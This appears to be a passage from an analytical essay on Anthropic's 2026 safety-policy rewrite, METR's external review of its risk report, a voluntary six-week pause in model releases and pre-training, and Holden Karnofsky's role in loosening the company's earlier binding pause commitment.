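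METR examined Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Outside review should bring this kind of disagreement into the open, but in 2024 outsiders had doubted that companies would give anyone enough access to do so.

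The public still couldn't assess much of the evidence. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of checking the argument themselves.

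### A pause without a rule

On 30 November, twenty days after the amendment, Amodei announced the pause Eadicicco reported in the general release of new advanced models. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* that Anthropic would also delay pre-training of its next leading model by at least six weeks and move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work. Within hours, OpenAI's leaders wrote that they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model.

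This is better evidence of caution than any sentence in the policy. Anthropic is not known to have paused under the old promise, and it did pause without one. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and argued for slowing down enough to build it safely. He said he would stop if he came to believe that nobody could do that.

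A voluntary pause can't fully replace a rule, mainly because the company decides when it starts and ends. Under version 1.0, a pause in training had to last until Anthropic had put specified safeguards in place. If the company ended its 2026 pause early, critics could call the decision unwise but not a breach of the policy. Staff who wanted a longer pause would also have no written requirement to cite. Amodei described the measures as first steps that he hoped to "formalize over time", so he evidently saw some value in firmer rules.

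The old rule wasn't fully binding either, because the Board could amend it and the competitor footnote allowed an exception. But Anthropic would have had to amend the rule or invoke the footnote publicly, just when it wanted to go ahead, and explain why its earlier standard no longer applied. That would have made it harder to give in to pressure, even if it couldn't have stopped a determined company.

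OpenAI's response also casts some doubt on the reasoning behind the rewrite. Karnofsky had written that some companies would see a unilateral slowdown as an opportunity, and that he did not believe any leading company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this. Anthropic's pause doesn't contradict his prediction about leading companies, because it didn't follow from the company's policy and six weeks may not be significant. But at least one major rival also held back, which suggests that coordination was less hopeless than he thought in February.

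Amodei now wants governments to block models that "reach certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security". This would apply a rule very close to Anthropic's 2023 promise to every developer by law. The proposal fits the company's argument that such a rule works only if everyone follows it, and it partly answers the complaint that Anthropic should push harder for regulation. It also suggests that Amodei objected to following the rule alone rather than to the rule itself. That points to competitive pressure more than a design flaw as the reason for the rewrite.

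### What Karnofsky's role means for the departure explanation

Karnofsky wanted the policy loosened, so nobody had to remove him to loosen it. He knew the reasons behind the original design unusually well and used that knowledge to argue for replacing it. A company can therefore drop its central safety promise on the advice of someone who cares a great deal about safety.

The rewrite also met some internal resistance. Karnofsky mentioned a "fair amount of discussion", particularly inside the company, about whether the Roadmap would motivate people as strongly as the old threat of delay. So at least some employees were still there to raise the objection, and the Board approved the change anyway. It is unknown how many disagreed or how strongly.

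Someone who thinks departures explain the weaker policy could reply that Karnofsky's arrival had the same effect as a departure. Anthropic gave the drafting to a person who had never wanted companies to pause alone, and version 3.0 might have looked quite different if the company had chosen someone who believed in binding promises. This is a fair point about the importance of individuals, but it concerns whom a company hires and listens to rather than whom it loses.

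Karnofsky also had no formal vote, so he can't have been the only person in favour. The people who did have one might have made a similar change without him, though perhaps later and with less to replace the old promise. If he had resigned in 2025, Anthropic would have appeared to lose a safety leader, but it might have kept its promise for longer.
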